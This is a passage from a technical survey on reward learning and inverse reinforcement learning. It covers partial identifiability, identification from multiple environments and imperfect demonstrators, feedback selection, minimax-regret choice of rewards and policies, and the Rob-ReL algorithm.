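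Limited data create the same difficulty. In the earlier example, where 73 out of 100 answers favour the walk over three "stay" actions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in return is about 0.6 to 1.5. The remaining rewards therefore disagree on the exact difference, and more answers would narrow the interval without closing it. Yet a prediction of 1.05 is off by at most about 0.45 for any reward in this range. Skalse and colleagues present their results as limits for infinite data and leave how much information finite samples contain to future work.

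Lazzati and Metelli also argue that exact agreement is hard to verify except for simple feedback and applications. This criticism is fair when, for example, someone combines a suboptimal demonstration with a few comparisons. The transformation results do not cover that combination, and the reward does not determine a suboptimal demonstrator's policy, since many policies can be equally close to optimal.

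### Exact agreement and zero loss

Instead of agreement, Lazzati and Metelli ask for an object z in Z_g that satisfies

L_g(r, z) ≤ Δ for every r in R_F.

They state that setting Δ to zero recovers the condition of Skalse and colleagues, on the grounds that all feasible rewards would then have the same loss-minimising objects. This is true if each reward has only one such object, as when predicting the strength of a preference, where only the true difference in return gives zero loss.

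The claim is false for planning because a reward can have several optimal policies. Suppose the feasible set consists of r_press and r_0 in the original corridor. Always pressing "right" is optimal under both, so it meets the threshold condition with Δ = 0. But every policy is optimal under r_0, while staying put is not optimal under r_press, so the two sets of optimal policies differ. Exact agreement therefore guarantees that a zero-loss policy exists, but such a policy can also exist without exact agreement.

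This difference affects the oldest form of inverse reinforcement learning. Because r_0 fits any optimal demonstrator, the feasible rewards don't all have the same set of optimal policies whenever another feasible reward makes some policies better than others. Copying the demonstrator in the same environment still has zero loss under every feasible reward.

Skalse and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the demonstrator uses every optimal action, which rules out r_0 unless all actions are optimal. They note that without this assumption, an equivalence relation cannot describe the ambiguity well. In the corridor, for example, r_0 shares one optimal policy with r_press and another with −r_press, which penalises each press. But r_press and −r_press have no optimal policy in common. The feasible sets for different demonstrations therefore overlap at r_0, so they do not form separate groups.

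The stronger condition is still the right one for a learner that deploys an arbitrary feasible reward and leaves the planning to someone else. The learner can rule out losses, whichever reward it picks and however the planner breaks ties, only if every policy that is optimal for one feasible reward is optimal for all the others. Equivalently, all feasible rewards must have the same set of optimal policies, or the planning loss L_PL between any two members of R_F must be zero.

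A tie-breaking rule can sometimes close the gap. If the planner always prefers "right" when actions are equally good, it takes the same walk under r_0 and r_press. Whenever a policy is optimal for every feasible reward, some rule makes the planner choose it, but the right rule can depend on the feasible set. Suppose a learner makes a single choice among three actions, and the candidate rewards are (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). Each pair of rewards shares exactly one best action, but that action is different for each pair, so no rule fixed in advance works for every pair. If all three rewards are feasible, no action is best under all of them, and the smallest loss the learner can guarantee is 1/3, by choosing each action with equal probability.

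## Collecting feedback that shrinks the set

When the remaining rewards disagree, the standard solution in the literature, according to Lazzati and Metelli, is to collect more feedback until the feasible set contains almost nothing except the target reward. If this works, the learner needs no rule for choosing among candidates. But more data of the same kind cannot remove partial identifiability, so the new feedback has to differ from the old, for example by coming from another environment.

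### Experiments with an optimal agent

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two sources of ambiguity. Rewards are representationally ambiguous if they lead to the same optimal policies in every possible environment. Amin and Singh prove that two rewards that depend only on the state are ambiguous in this way exactly when they become equal after being shifted and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same preferences in different units. All other ambiguity is experimental, and observing the agent in new environments can remove it. No experiment can rule out a constant reward, so they require correct answers only for agents that have some preference.

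Suppose first that an experimenter can set the transition probabilities freely and sees the agent's whole policy in each environment. To compare two states, the experimenter lets one action keep the agent where it is and the other move it to the other state. If the agent stays, it finds its current state at least as rewarding as the other. One environment can contain many such pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same method can find the worst state.

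For every other state s, the agent then chooses between staying in s forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. An agent that is indifferent at α = 0.3 gives s a reward of 0.7 on the scale from 0 to 1. Each new environment adjusts α for all states at once and halves the possible range of each reward. With d states, the number of environments needed for accuracy ε is of order log(d/ε), or about 20 for 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01.

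In practice, experimenters have to choose from a limited list of environments. Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that picks the environment guaranteed to remove the most volume from the feasible set, however the agent behaves there. They prove that this rule needs at most a logarithmic factor more environments than the best strategy.

They tested an approximate version on mazes of 10 × 10 cells, where the experimenter could place walls. One cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in any cell's reward stayed above 5, even for the best of many combinations of maze and settings. After 25 mazes, the greedy rule had reduced the average error to 0.27, while the better of two random strategies was still at 0.97, which the greedy rule had reached after 16 mazes. These results are for a simulated agent that never errs and whose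 complete policy is visible.

Changing the environment is essential here. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that even in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a person can actively help the learner, the ambiguity remains if the two only ever act in one environment.

### Why two environments can be enough

Suppose we know β and observe a soft-optimal agent in two environments, with policies π1 and π2, transitions p1 and p2, and discount factors γ1 and γ2. The formula that Cao and colleagues proved for a single environment, which gives the reward in terms of the policy and a value function, holds in both, with unknown value functions v1 and v2. The reward is the same in both, so subtracting one version of the formula from the other eliminates it:

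[v1(s) − γ1 Σ_s' p1(s' | s, a) v1(s')] − [v2(s) − γ2 Σ_s' p2(s' | s, a) v2(s')] = (1/β) log [π2(a | s) / π1(a | s)].

We can observe everything on the right. With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. Any two solutions differ by a pair of functions w1 and w2 that satisfy

w1(s) − γ1 Σ_s' p1(s' | s, a) w1(s') = w2(s) − γ2 Σ_s' p2(s' | s, a) w2(s') for every s and a.

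The constants w1 = c and w2 = c(1 − γ1)/(1 − γ2) always satisfy this. They add (1 − γ1)c to every reward, which does not affect behaviour when episodes never end. If there are no other solutions, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a computable test for this. The coefficients of the equations form a matrix with nk rows and 2n columns, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1. For three environments, the corresponding matrix must have rank 3n − 1.

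In the three-state example of Fu and colleagues, action a leads from S to A, action b leads from S to B, and the agent then returns to S. The example shows that the second environment has to be well chosen. Suppose the second environment swaps the effects of a and b and has the same discount factor. This rules out the false reward for choosing a in S, because the agent now favours b. But the equations still allow w1 = w2 = w for any w with w(A) = w(B). We can therefore raise the rewards in A and B by one amount and the reward in S by another without changing either policy, since the agent spends every other step in S whatever it does.

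A different second environment solves the problem. In it, action b keeps the agent where it is, and action a moves it from S to A, from A to B, and from B to S. In the first environment, both actions have the same effect in A, so the left side of the condition is the same for both. The right sides must then be equal too, so w2(A) = w2(B). The equations for B similarly give w2(B) = w2(S), so only constants remain.

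Two agents with different discount factors can also be enough, even in the same environment, provided that only constant functions of the state have the same expected next value under every action. Cao and colleagues found the same condition for state-only rewards. A corridor without a time limit satisfies it, because "right" and "stay" lead to neighbouring cells. The more patient agent gives more weight to where a press leads, but both agents get the same immediate reward for the press. The three-state example fails the condition because the agent cannot influence when it returns to S.

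A time limit can have a similar effect, since an agent with one step left faces a different problem from an agent with several. Cao and colleagues consider rewards that don't change over time, in a deterministic environment where the agent can remain in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps. They prove that episodes of d + 1 steps are enough to identify the reward up to a constant. For the corridor, this means four steps instead of three.

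These results assume that policies and transitions are known exactly. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations are close to redundant, small errors in the estimates can cause large errors in the reward. With two discount factors, for example, the reward error is roughly inversely proportional to the difference between the factors. Agents with factors of 0.90 and 0.91 would therefore need about 100 times as much data as agents with factors of 0.80 and 0.90, other things being equal. A tiny error in the estimated transitions can also raise the rank used in the rank test and make an unidentifiable reward look identifiable, so *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a separate condition for estimated transitions.

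It also proves that no number of environments is enough if the state includes a variable that the agent cannot influence in any of them, such as the weather in the earlier robot example. This holds even if it rains more often in some environments than in others. To learn whether the robot's reward is higher when it rains, we would have to observe the robot somewhere it can choose its weather, for example by travelling. Alternatively, we can assume the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, which leaves fewer unknowns.

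### Combining imperfect demonstrators

So far, every demonstrator has followed the assumed model exactly. Kim and colleagues ask whether several demonstrators who are all bad at a task can together reveal what a perfect demonstrator would. Each demonstrator k comes with a bound t_k on how much return it loses. They extend their linear program for a single demonstrator by requiring that the same function v satisfies, for every k,

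(1 − γ) v(s_0) − ⟨d^k, r⟩ ≤ t_k.

Here d^k is the visitation distribution of demonstrator k, scaled so that its entries sum to one. As before, the rewards are non-negative and sum to one. Since v depends only on the reward, each new demonstrator adds one inequality and no new unknowns.

A new demonstrator shrinks the feasible set exactly when its bound is below the largest loss it would have under any reward still in the set. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler sufficient condition. If earlier demonstrators visited m state-action pairs and the new one spends a share α of its time on other pairs, the set shrinks whenever the new bound is less than α/m. This is because all the earlier demonstrators are optimal under a reward of 1/m for each pair visited so far and zero elsewhere, but the new one loses α/m under it, so its bound rules that reward out. The condition is demanding. If m is 50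 and α is 0.2, the bound must be below 0.004 to meet this condition.

The two recovery theorems concern the optimal policy for the true reward, whose visitation distribution is d*. Nobody demonstrates this policy. Kim and colleagues measure what is still missing by its largest loss under any feasible reward:

Gap = max_(r∈R_F) [J*(r; p) − ⟨d*, r⟩],

with returns on the same scale as the bounds. If the gap is zero, every remaining reward makes the truly optimal policy optimal. Both theorems assume that the bounds do not exclude any of the rewards the learner wants to recover.

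The first theorem applies when some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal. If the mixture has visitation distribution d and average bound t, then

Gap ≤ ‖d − d*‖₁ + t,

where ‖d − d*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the entries. The mixture loses at most t under any feasible reward, because its loss is the average of the demonstrators' losses. Replacing d by d* changes the return by at most ‖d − d*‖₁, since no reward exceeds 1.

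The second theorem does not need a near-optimal demonstrator or mixture. Take any reward r̃ under which the optimal policy loses more than δ. The theorem requires a demonstrator k and a reference reward r', for which d* is optimal, such that

⟨r̃ − r', d* − d^k⟩ > 0, and demonstrator k loses between t_k − δ and t_k under r'.

If this holds for every such r̃, the gap is at most δ. The proof splits demonstrator k's loss under r̃ into two parts. The first is the optimal policy's loss, which is more than δ. The second is ⟨r̃, d* − d^k⟩, which is more than ⟨r', d* − d^k⟩, the demonstrator's loss under r'. That loss is at least t_k − δ, so the total exceeds t_k and demonstrator k's constraint rules out r̃. Finitely many demonstrators are enough to cover all such rewards.

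A bad demonstrator can thus be as useful as a good one, but only if its bound is tight. If a demonstrator loses 0.1 under the reference reward and the learner knows only that it loses at most 0.3, the theorem cannot guarantee a gap below 0.2 from that demonstrator. And even a gap of zero still leaves the ambiguity of a single optimal demonstrator, including the constant reward. Kim and colleagues therefore add a selection rule:

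choose r in R_F to maximise ⟨r, d̄ − d_base⟩,

where d̄ is the average visitation distribution of the demonstrators and d_base is that of a baseline policy known to be much worse. This is again a way of breaking ties, like the margins of earlier algorithms.

They tested the method in a grid of 20 × 20 cells with 20 portals that teleport any agent that uses them. The demonstrators ignored any portal they did not know about. In the first test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the second, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The method received 100 trajectories from each demonstrator and a bound of 0.1 for all of them. The table gives the loss of the optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

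| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly knowledgeable | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly knowledgeable | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum-entropy fitting barely improves in the second test because it models the demonstrators' pooled behaviour, and nearly all of them ignore any given portal. Kim and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist even when their first theorem guarantees an arbitrarily small gap, and that a method based on ranking the demonstrators can fail in the same way.

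A weakness of the measure used in the table is that a constant reward would get a perfect score of zero. The selection rule avoids constant rewards when better ones are available, but the results do not show how well a policy trained on the learned reward would perform.

A second experiment used the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B to solve arithmetic problems by calling up to five tools in sequence, such as "add" or "divide". Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls for the others. Kim and colleagues measured how often the trained model scored the optimal response above one with at most one wrong call. This win rate averaged 0.702 for their method and 0.323 for maximum entropy, while a constant reward would get 0.5. Their method's win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. Much of its advantage was therefore already there before there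 were any constraints to combine.

In practice, someone has to supply the bounds. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown bounds by starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. This is reasonable, but the recovery theorems no longer apply if a bound becomes tight enough to exclude the true reward.

### Choosing what to ask

People's time is limited, so it matters which feedback a learner requests. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. It assumes that people never err and that rewards are weighted sums of known features.

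With unlimited data from one environment, comparisons leave the smallest feasible set. Every other kind of feedback amounts to a comparison between particular trajectories. A demonstration, for instance, compares the best trajectory with others from the same starting state, but does not rank two bad trajectories. In the corridor, someone with reward r_press prefers two presses to one, which implies y ≥ 0. A demonstration of the walk allows negative y if x is large enough. The proofs assume that at least one comparison adds something new, which does not always hold. If the target is r_cell, all episodes except the walk have the same return, so strict preferences add nothing to the demonstration.

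The order changes when there are only a few queries. In a small grid with a budget of five, demonstrations left the smallest feasible set because each one compares the chosen action with every alternative in each state along the way. Comparisons matched demonstrations after about 15 to 20 queries, while corrections and emergency stops still left much larger sets. These counts treat a full demonstration as one query, although giving one may take a person much longer than answering a comparison.

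Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback of all these kinds can be insufficient if it comes from a single environment. If another environment allows differences between trajectories that the first cannot produce, some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first but contradicts feedback from the second. For example, if episodes in the corridor last only two steps, no trajectory reaches cell 3, so no feedback can reveal x.

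The HSCOT algorithm first picks environments that add as many new constraints as possible, then picks individual pieces of feedback in the same way. It was tested on two families of 50 grid environments, with 10 held out from each. Policies from the learned rewards had zero regret in the held-out environments of the first family and almost none in the second, where the agent had to avoid lava. Choosing feedback at random with the same budget led to clearly higher regret. With random feedback, emergency stops worked better than comparisons in the lava environments, because people stopped the agent just before it entered the lava, whereas two random trajectories seldom differed in whether they entered it.

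However, HSCOT is a teaching method in which the teacher already knows the true reward, so the experiments show how efficiently such a teacher could convey it. Working out what to ask without knowing the reward is harder, and the greedy rule of Amin and Singh addresses that problem.

Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, study how many comparisons a learner needs to find a reward that predicts a person's preferences between all pairs of trajectories. If the person never errs and the learner must prepare all its questions in advance, the worst case requires at least

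H · |S||A| · (|S||A| − 1) / 2

comparisons, because the learner has to check the order of every two state-action pairs at each step. If it can choose each question after seeing the previous answers, the problem resembles sorting, and the lower bound falls to the order of H · |S||A| · log₂(|S||A|). With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, the first bound is 3,900 and the second is roughly 1,000.

Drago and colleagues prove that stopping even one necessary comparison early can leave an error as large as the whole range of rewards. But they measure error as the Hausdorff distance between sets of rewards, which counts mistakes that would never affect a decision. A learner that only needs a good policy can often manage with much less feedback. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studies which states to label with rewards when only some can be labeled. The most useful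 labels were those along optimal trajectories and those that helped the agent recover after leaving them. With well-chosen labels, the agent learned a near-optimal policy from far fewer labels than full supervision would use.

Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, a learner that could observe the preference probabilities directly would need only H(|S||A| − 1) comparisons in the worst case, or 195 in the example. For a learner that has to estimate them from repeated answers, Drago and colleagues find that comparisons are most useful when people are almost evenly split. This is because the log-odds change slowly with the probability near 0.5 and quickly near 0 or 1. To estimate a difference in return with the same precision, the learner needs about five times as many answers when people prefer one trajectory 95% of the time as when they are evenly split.

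Their algorithm therefore looks for a chain in which each state-action pair is compared with one of similar reward. Even with a perfect chain of 40 pairs, reducing the standard error between its two ends to 0.1 takes about 15,600 answers per comparison in the example, or 3 million for all five steps. Drago and colleagues suggest that the preference for near ties may be a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model itself. The method also assumes that the learner can construct any trajectory it needs to ask about, including ones that would be difficult or impossible to produce in the real environment.

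### When more feedback is unavailable

Lazzati and Metelli object that a learner often cannot get the feedback it needs. Someone who has only old recordings of a driver cannot send the driver to another city or ask which of two routes the driver would have preferred. Even when new data are available, they may be expensive and leave the same ambiguity, as with the swapped actions in the three-state example.

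The rank test can help avoid such wasted effort. It depends only on the transitions and discount factors, so a learner that knows these can run it before observing anyone in the new environment. There is no equally simple test for an optimal or imperfect demonstrator, because how useful a new constraint is depends on what the demonstrator does. The learner can still calculate how much each possible observation would shrink the feasible set, as the greedy rule does, and compare this with the effort of collecting it.

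## Choosing for the worst case

A learner that cannot get more feedback still has to deploy something. The worst-case rule picks

z_F,g ∈ argmin_(z∈Z_g) max_(r∈R_F) L_g(r, z),

the object whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest. The loss that remains is

I_F,g = min_(z∈Z_g) max_(r∈R_F) L_g(r, z),

which Lazzati and Metelli call the uninformativeness of the feedback F for the application g. If r* is in R_F, the deployed object loses at most I_F,g. A learner can compute this number without knowing r* and compare it with the loss its user is willing to accept.

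In the corridor with six cells and five steps, the candidates are r_cell, r_press and r_0. Of the three policies compared earlier, the one that presses three times, stays once and presses again has the smallest worst-case regret, which is 1. No other policy does better. A step earns reward under both r_cell and r_press only if the agent presses its way into cell 3, which can happen only once, so over five steps the returns under the two rewards add up to at most 6. The best possible returns are 3 and 5, which add up to 8. The two regrets therefore total at least 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more.

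The uninformativeness is thus 1 for planning in the longer corridor and 0 for planning in the original one, because the walk is optimal in the original corridor under all three candidates. Adding every weighted average of the three rewards to the set of candidates would change neither number. For a fixed policy, regret is convex in the reward, so its largest value over the enlarged set occurs at one of the original candidates.

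### Worst-case return and worst-case regret

Versions of this rule are older than the general framework. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire describe a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the reward. The learner solves

min_π max_(r∈R) [J^πE(r; p) − J^π(r; p)],

where R contains all weighted averages of some known features. Syed and Schapire assume that every feature is desirable, so the weights are never negative. Copying the demonstrator makes the bracket zero for every reward, so the solution is never worse than the demonstrator and may be better. Suppose the demonstrator in the original corridor presses once and then stays, and R contains the weighted averages of r_cell and r_press. The walk earns 1 more than the demonstrator under r_cell and 2 more under r_press, so it is better by at least 1 whatever the weights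 are. If R also contained the negative of every reward, any improvement under r would be a loss under −r, and the learner could do no better than match the demonstrator.

In this game the demonstration is only a baseline and rules out no rewards. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, start from a set of rewards narrowed down by a user's answers and look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over that set. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance*, keep the rewards consistent with demonstrations, but maximise the smallest return instead of minimising the largest regret. Their trained agents imitate the demonstrator in familiar states and avoid states that might be harmful.

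Return and regret can lead to different choices. The table shows the returns in the longer corridor. The last row subtracts 1 from r_press at every step, which leaves the person's preferences between policies unchanged.

| If the target is | Press three times, then stay | Press at every step | Press three times, stay, press |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_cell | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| r_press | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| r_press − 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

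With r_cell and r_press as the candidates, maximising the smallest return means stopping in cell 3, which guarantees a return of 3. If we replace r_press by r_press − 1, the same rule selects pressing at every step, which guarantees 0, so the choice reverses although nobody's preferences have changed. If r_0 is also a candidate, no policy can guarantee more than 0 in either case. When the candidates are r_cell, r_press and r_0, all three policies guarantee 0, so the rule no longer distinguishes between them.

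Regret avoids both problems because it compares a policy with the best policy under the same reward. Subtracting a constant from every step lowers both returns equally, and r_0 contributes zero regret. But regret still depends on scale. If we double r_press, its regrets become 4, 0 and 2, and the policy with the lowest worst-case regret stops in cell 3 with probability 1/3 and otherwise keeps pressing. That regret is 4/3. A worst-case learner therefore needs a defensible common scale for the candidates, even though the feedback may contain no information about scale.

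Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) apply the same distinction to language models in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization For Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*. They minimise the largest regret over plausible perturbations of a learned reward, whereas earlier methods maximised the smallest value. The worst perturbation for each prompt has an explicit formula, so the method only adds a simple bonus to ordinary policy-gradient training. In their experiments, it was less cautious than the value-based version and did more than existing methods to reduce over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality falls.

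In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) use the worst case for a different reason, to protect against sampling error. They fit a reward to comparisons, build a confidence set around it, and choose the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set, measured against a reference. An action that appears in few comparisons may look excellent by chance, and a policy that maximises the fitted reward would choose it.

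The earlier example, in which 73 of 100 answers favoured the walk, shows how the two kinds of uncertainty differ. The confidence interval gives a band of rewards around the line x + 3y = 1. More answers narrow the band but cannot shorten the line. The pessimism of Zhu and colleagues is mainly meant to handle the width of the band, while the worst-case rule of Lazzati and Metelli also covers the length of the line. The two approaches become similar when the data leave some direction completely unexplored, because the confidence set then stays wide in that direction too.

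### The centre of the feasible set

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) illustrate the rule with a speeding driver in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, an earlier version of their work. A driver who is late goes 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 50. We want to predict the driver's speed when they are not late. Two rewards fit the observation. Under the first, the driver always likes to go fast, which predicts 100 km/h. Under the second, the driver breaks the limit only when late, which predicts 50 km/h.

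If the loss is the difference between the predicted and actual speed, a prediction of 100 or 50 can be wrong by 50, while a prediction of 75 is wrong by at most 25. Neither feasible reward predicts 75, so the safest reward to deploy is one we know is not the target.

When the learner deploys a reward, L_g measures how far apart two rewards are for the application. A Chebyshev centre of R_F is a reward whose largest loss to any member of R_F is as small as possible. That loss is the Chebyshev radius, and it equals the uninformativeness. In the driver example, 75 is a Chebyshev centre, the radius is 25, and the diameter, which is the largest loss between two members of R_F, is 50.

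The prediction of 75 is also certain to be wrong by exactly 25, whichever reward is the target. The rule that chose it is sensible only if the loss suits the purpose of the prediction. A prediction of 75 is fine for setting aside time for the journey, if small errors do less harm than large ones. It is of little use for predicting whether the driver will obey the limit, since 75 implies a definite answer that the feedback does not support. For that question the loss should be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the learner can do no better than toss a coin, which has an expected loss of 0.5.

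The centre can lie outside R_F even when R_F is convex. The driver's feasible set is not convex, since it has only two members, and adding the rewards between them could add one that predicts 75. But suppose an agent chooses once among three actions, and R_F contains (1, 0, 0.5), (0, 1, 0.5) and all their weighted averages. Under the planning loss L_PL, a reward that makes the third action uniquely best loses at most 0.5. No reward in R_F makes the third action uniquely best, because each gives at least 0.5 to one of the first two. The equal average (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) doesn't guarantee a loss of at most 0.5 either, because the planner may break the tie in favour of an action worth 0 under the target.

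With Euclidean distance, the centre of a closed convex set is always inside the set, because moving an outside point to the nearest point of the set brings it closer to every member. This need not hold for another common distance, the largest difference between corresponding entries. One example is the set of all weighted averages of the rewards (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1). Its centre under that distance is (0, 0, 0), which is outside the set because the entries of every reward in the set sum to at least 1.

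The centre also depends on the application. A learner with two applications needs to compute a separate centre for each, because a single reward used for both can have a larger worst-case loss in each application than the reward chosen for that application alone.

### How much better than an arbitrary feasible reward

A learner that deploys an arbitrary member of R_F can lose as much as the diameter D, while one that follows the worst-case rule loses at most the radius I. How much the rule improves the guarantee therefore depends on the ratio of I to D.

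As noted earlier, I is at least D/2 for any loss that is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. To prove this, take two feasible rewards r1 and r2 whose distance is D. For any reward z the learner might deploy,

D = L_g(r1, r2) ≤ L_g(r1, z) + L_g(z, r2),

so at least one of the two losses on the right is D/2 or more. The worst-case rule can thus at best halve the guaranteed loss.

For Euclidean distance, Jung's theorem from 1901 limits the ratio from the other side. If rewards have n entries, then

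I ≤ D · √(n / (2(n + 1))) < 0.71 D.

The proof starts from the smallest ball that contains R_F, which has radius I. Its centre must be a weighted average of some members r_1, …, r_k on its surface, with k at most n + 1. Otherwise all the members on the surface would lie towards one side, and shifting the centre in that direction would allow a smaller ball. Let w_1, …, w_k be the weights. Measured from the centre, each r_i has length I and the weighted average is zero, so for every j

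Σ_i w_i ‖r_i − r_j‖² = 2I².

No distance on the left exceeds D, and the term for i = j is zero, so the left side is at most (1 − w_j) D². Adding these inequalities for all k values of j gives 2k · I² ≤ (k − 1) · D², and the theorem follows because k is at most n + 1. Two candidates give a ratio of exactly 0.5, and the corners of an equilateral triangle give about 0.58. Choosing the centre therefore cuts the guaranteed Euclidean error by between 29% and 50%.

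For planning, the choice of reward can reduce the guaranteed loss from H to zero. Lazzati and Metelli consider the feasible set of an optimal demonstrator in a deterministic environment, with rewards between 0 and 1. The set contains a reward under which the demonstrator earns 1 at every step, for a return of H, and some other policy earns nothing. It also contains a reward under which all policies are optimal. A learner that deploys the second reward may end up with the policy that earns nothing under the first, and so lose H if the first is the target. But if the learner deploys a reward for which the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal one, it loses nothing under any reward in the set. The earlier comparison of r_0 with r_press in the original corridor is an example.

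This result is consistent with the other two because the planning loss does not satisfy the triangle inequality. However, it overstates the advantage of the worst-case rule. The loss of H requires a learner that picks a reward under which all policies are equally good, and a planner that breaks ties as badly as possible. Margin maximisation already avoids such rewards here, and in an unchanged environment a learner could copy the demonstrator. The rule is more useful in new environments, where feasible rewards conflict and neither margin maximisation nor copying has a guarantee.

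### Why the best policy is often a mixture

When the candidates disagree about the best action, a random choice can protect against both possibilities. In the earlier example with one state and three actions, the candidates are r1 = (1, 0, 0) and r2 = (1 − Δ, 1, 0), with Δ between 0 and 1, and the best mixture plays the first action with probability 1/(1 + Δ). To see why, suppose the learner plays the first action with probability w and the second with probability 1 − w. Its losses are

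1 − w if the target is r1, and wΔ if the target is r2.

As w rises, the first loss falls and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. Both losses are then Δ/(1 + Δ).

| Δ | Probability of the first action | Worst-case loss | Loss if always playing the first action | Worst-case loss of an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
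| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The equal mixture is right only when Δ = 1. Randomising hardly matters when Δ is small, but it halves the guaranteed loss when the two candidates conflict completely.

To confirm that no policy has a lower worst-case loss, we can average each action's losses under r1 and r2, with a weight of Δ/(1 + Δ) on r1 and the rest on r2. The first two actions each have an average loss of Δ/(1 + Δ), and the third loses more. Every policy therefore loses at least Δ/(1 + Δ) on average, and its worst-case loss is at least its average loss.

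These weights are known as the least favourable prior. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a worst-case planner with finitely many candidates always behaves as though it held such a prior. The prior does not depend on how plausible the candidates are. With Δ = 0.01, it gives r1 a weight of only about 1%, because a higher weight would make the first action clearly better. A learner with good reason to think r2 is, say, a thousand times more likely than r1 would do better on average by playing the second action, but the worst-case rule ignores this information.

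### Rob-ReL

Finding the worst-case choice can be computationally hard, but it is easy when the task is to predict how strongly the person with reward r* prefers policy π1 to policy π2 in a target environment. Lazzati and Metelli give an algorithm for this task, Rob-ReL (Robustness for Reward Learning), with the absolute error of the prediction as the loss.

The feedback can include hard comparisons of trajectories, hard comparisons of policies and t-suboptimal demonstrators. These may come from different environments, as long as the environments share the same states, actions and horizon. All three kinds give convex sets of rewards, so R_F is convex.

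The difference in return, ⟨d^π1 − d^π2, r⟩, is linear in r. Over a convex set it takes every value between its minimum m and its maximum M. A prediction z can therefore be wrong by at most the larger of z − m and M − z, and this is smallest halfway between the two ends:

z_F,g = (M + m)/2 and I_F,g = (M − m)/2.

The diameter for this application is M − m, so the rule always halves the guaranteed error. Unlike in the driver example, some feasible reward gives the safest prediction. The average of a reward that attains M and one that attains m is in R_F because the set is convex, and it gives the midpoint because the difference in return is linear in the reward.

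For example, suppose the feedback in the original corridor consists of an optimal walk and a 73% preference for the walk over three "stay" actions. As shown earlier, if x is at most 1, the rewards x · r_cell + y · r_press that fit both form a segment from (1, 0) to (−0.5, 0.5). We want to predict how much the person would prefer stopping in cell 3 to pressing at every step in the longer corridor. The difference in return is 2x − 2y, which is 2 at one end of the segment and −2 at the other, so this feedback doesn't determine which policy the person prefers. The safest prediction is 0, which is off by at most 2.

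Rob-ReL computes the same quantities from data in three steps.

The algorithm estimates each policy's visitation distribution as the fraction of its recorded trajectories that include action a in state s at step h. A trajectory comparison needs no estimation because both trajectories are known. For a demonstrator, the algorithm also needs to know the best achievable return J* under any reward it might consider. It therefore explores the demonstrator's environment with RF-Express, which collects data for planning before a reward is specified, and estimates the transition probabilities. It does not need to explore the target environment, but it does need existing recordings of π1 and π2 running there.

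**Optimisation.** The algorithm then finds the smallest and largest values of ⟨d^π1 − d^π2, r⟩ over the estimated feasible set. It writes each piece of feedback as a constraint c_i(r) ≤ 0. For a demonstrator with bound t_i, for instance,

c_i(r) = J*(r; p_i) − J^πE(r; p_i) − t_i.

Each constraint gets a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0, which acts as a price for violating it. To find m, the algorithm looks for a balance point of

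⟨d^π1 − d^π2, r⟩ + Σ_i λ_i c_i(r)

by alternating two small updates. It first moves r in the direction that lowers this expression and clips each entry to the allowed range. It also raises the price of every constraint that r violates and lowers the price of the others, keeping all prices non-negative and their overall size bounded. For a demonstrator's constraint, finding the direction means planning for the current r and subtracting the demonstrator's visitation distribution from that of the resulting policy. The final estimate uses the average of all the rewards along the way. To find M, the algorithm does the same with the signs reversed.

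Rob-ReL returns the midpoint of the interval [m, M] as its prediction and the half-width as a guaranteed bound on the error. The interval also gives the largest possible error of a prediction z from any other method, which is the larger of z − m and M − z.

In small environments, a linear-programming solver could replace the alternating updates. Kim and colleagues' conditions express a demonstrator's constraint as linear inequalities in r and an extra function v, and the other constraints are already linear.

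### How much data Rob-ReL needs

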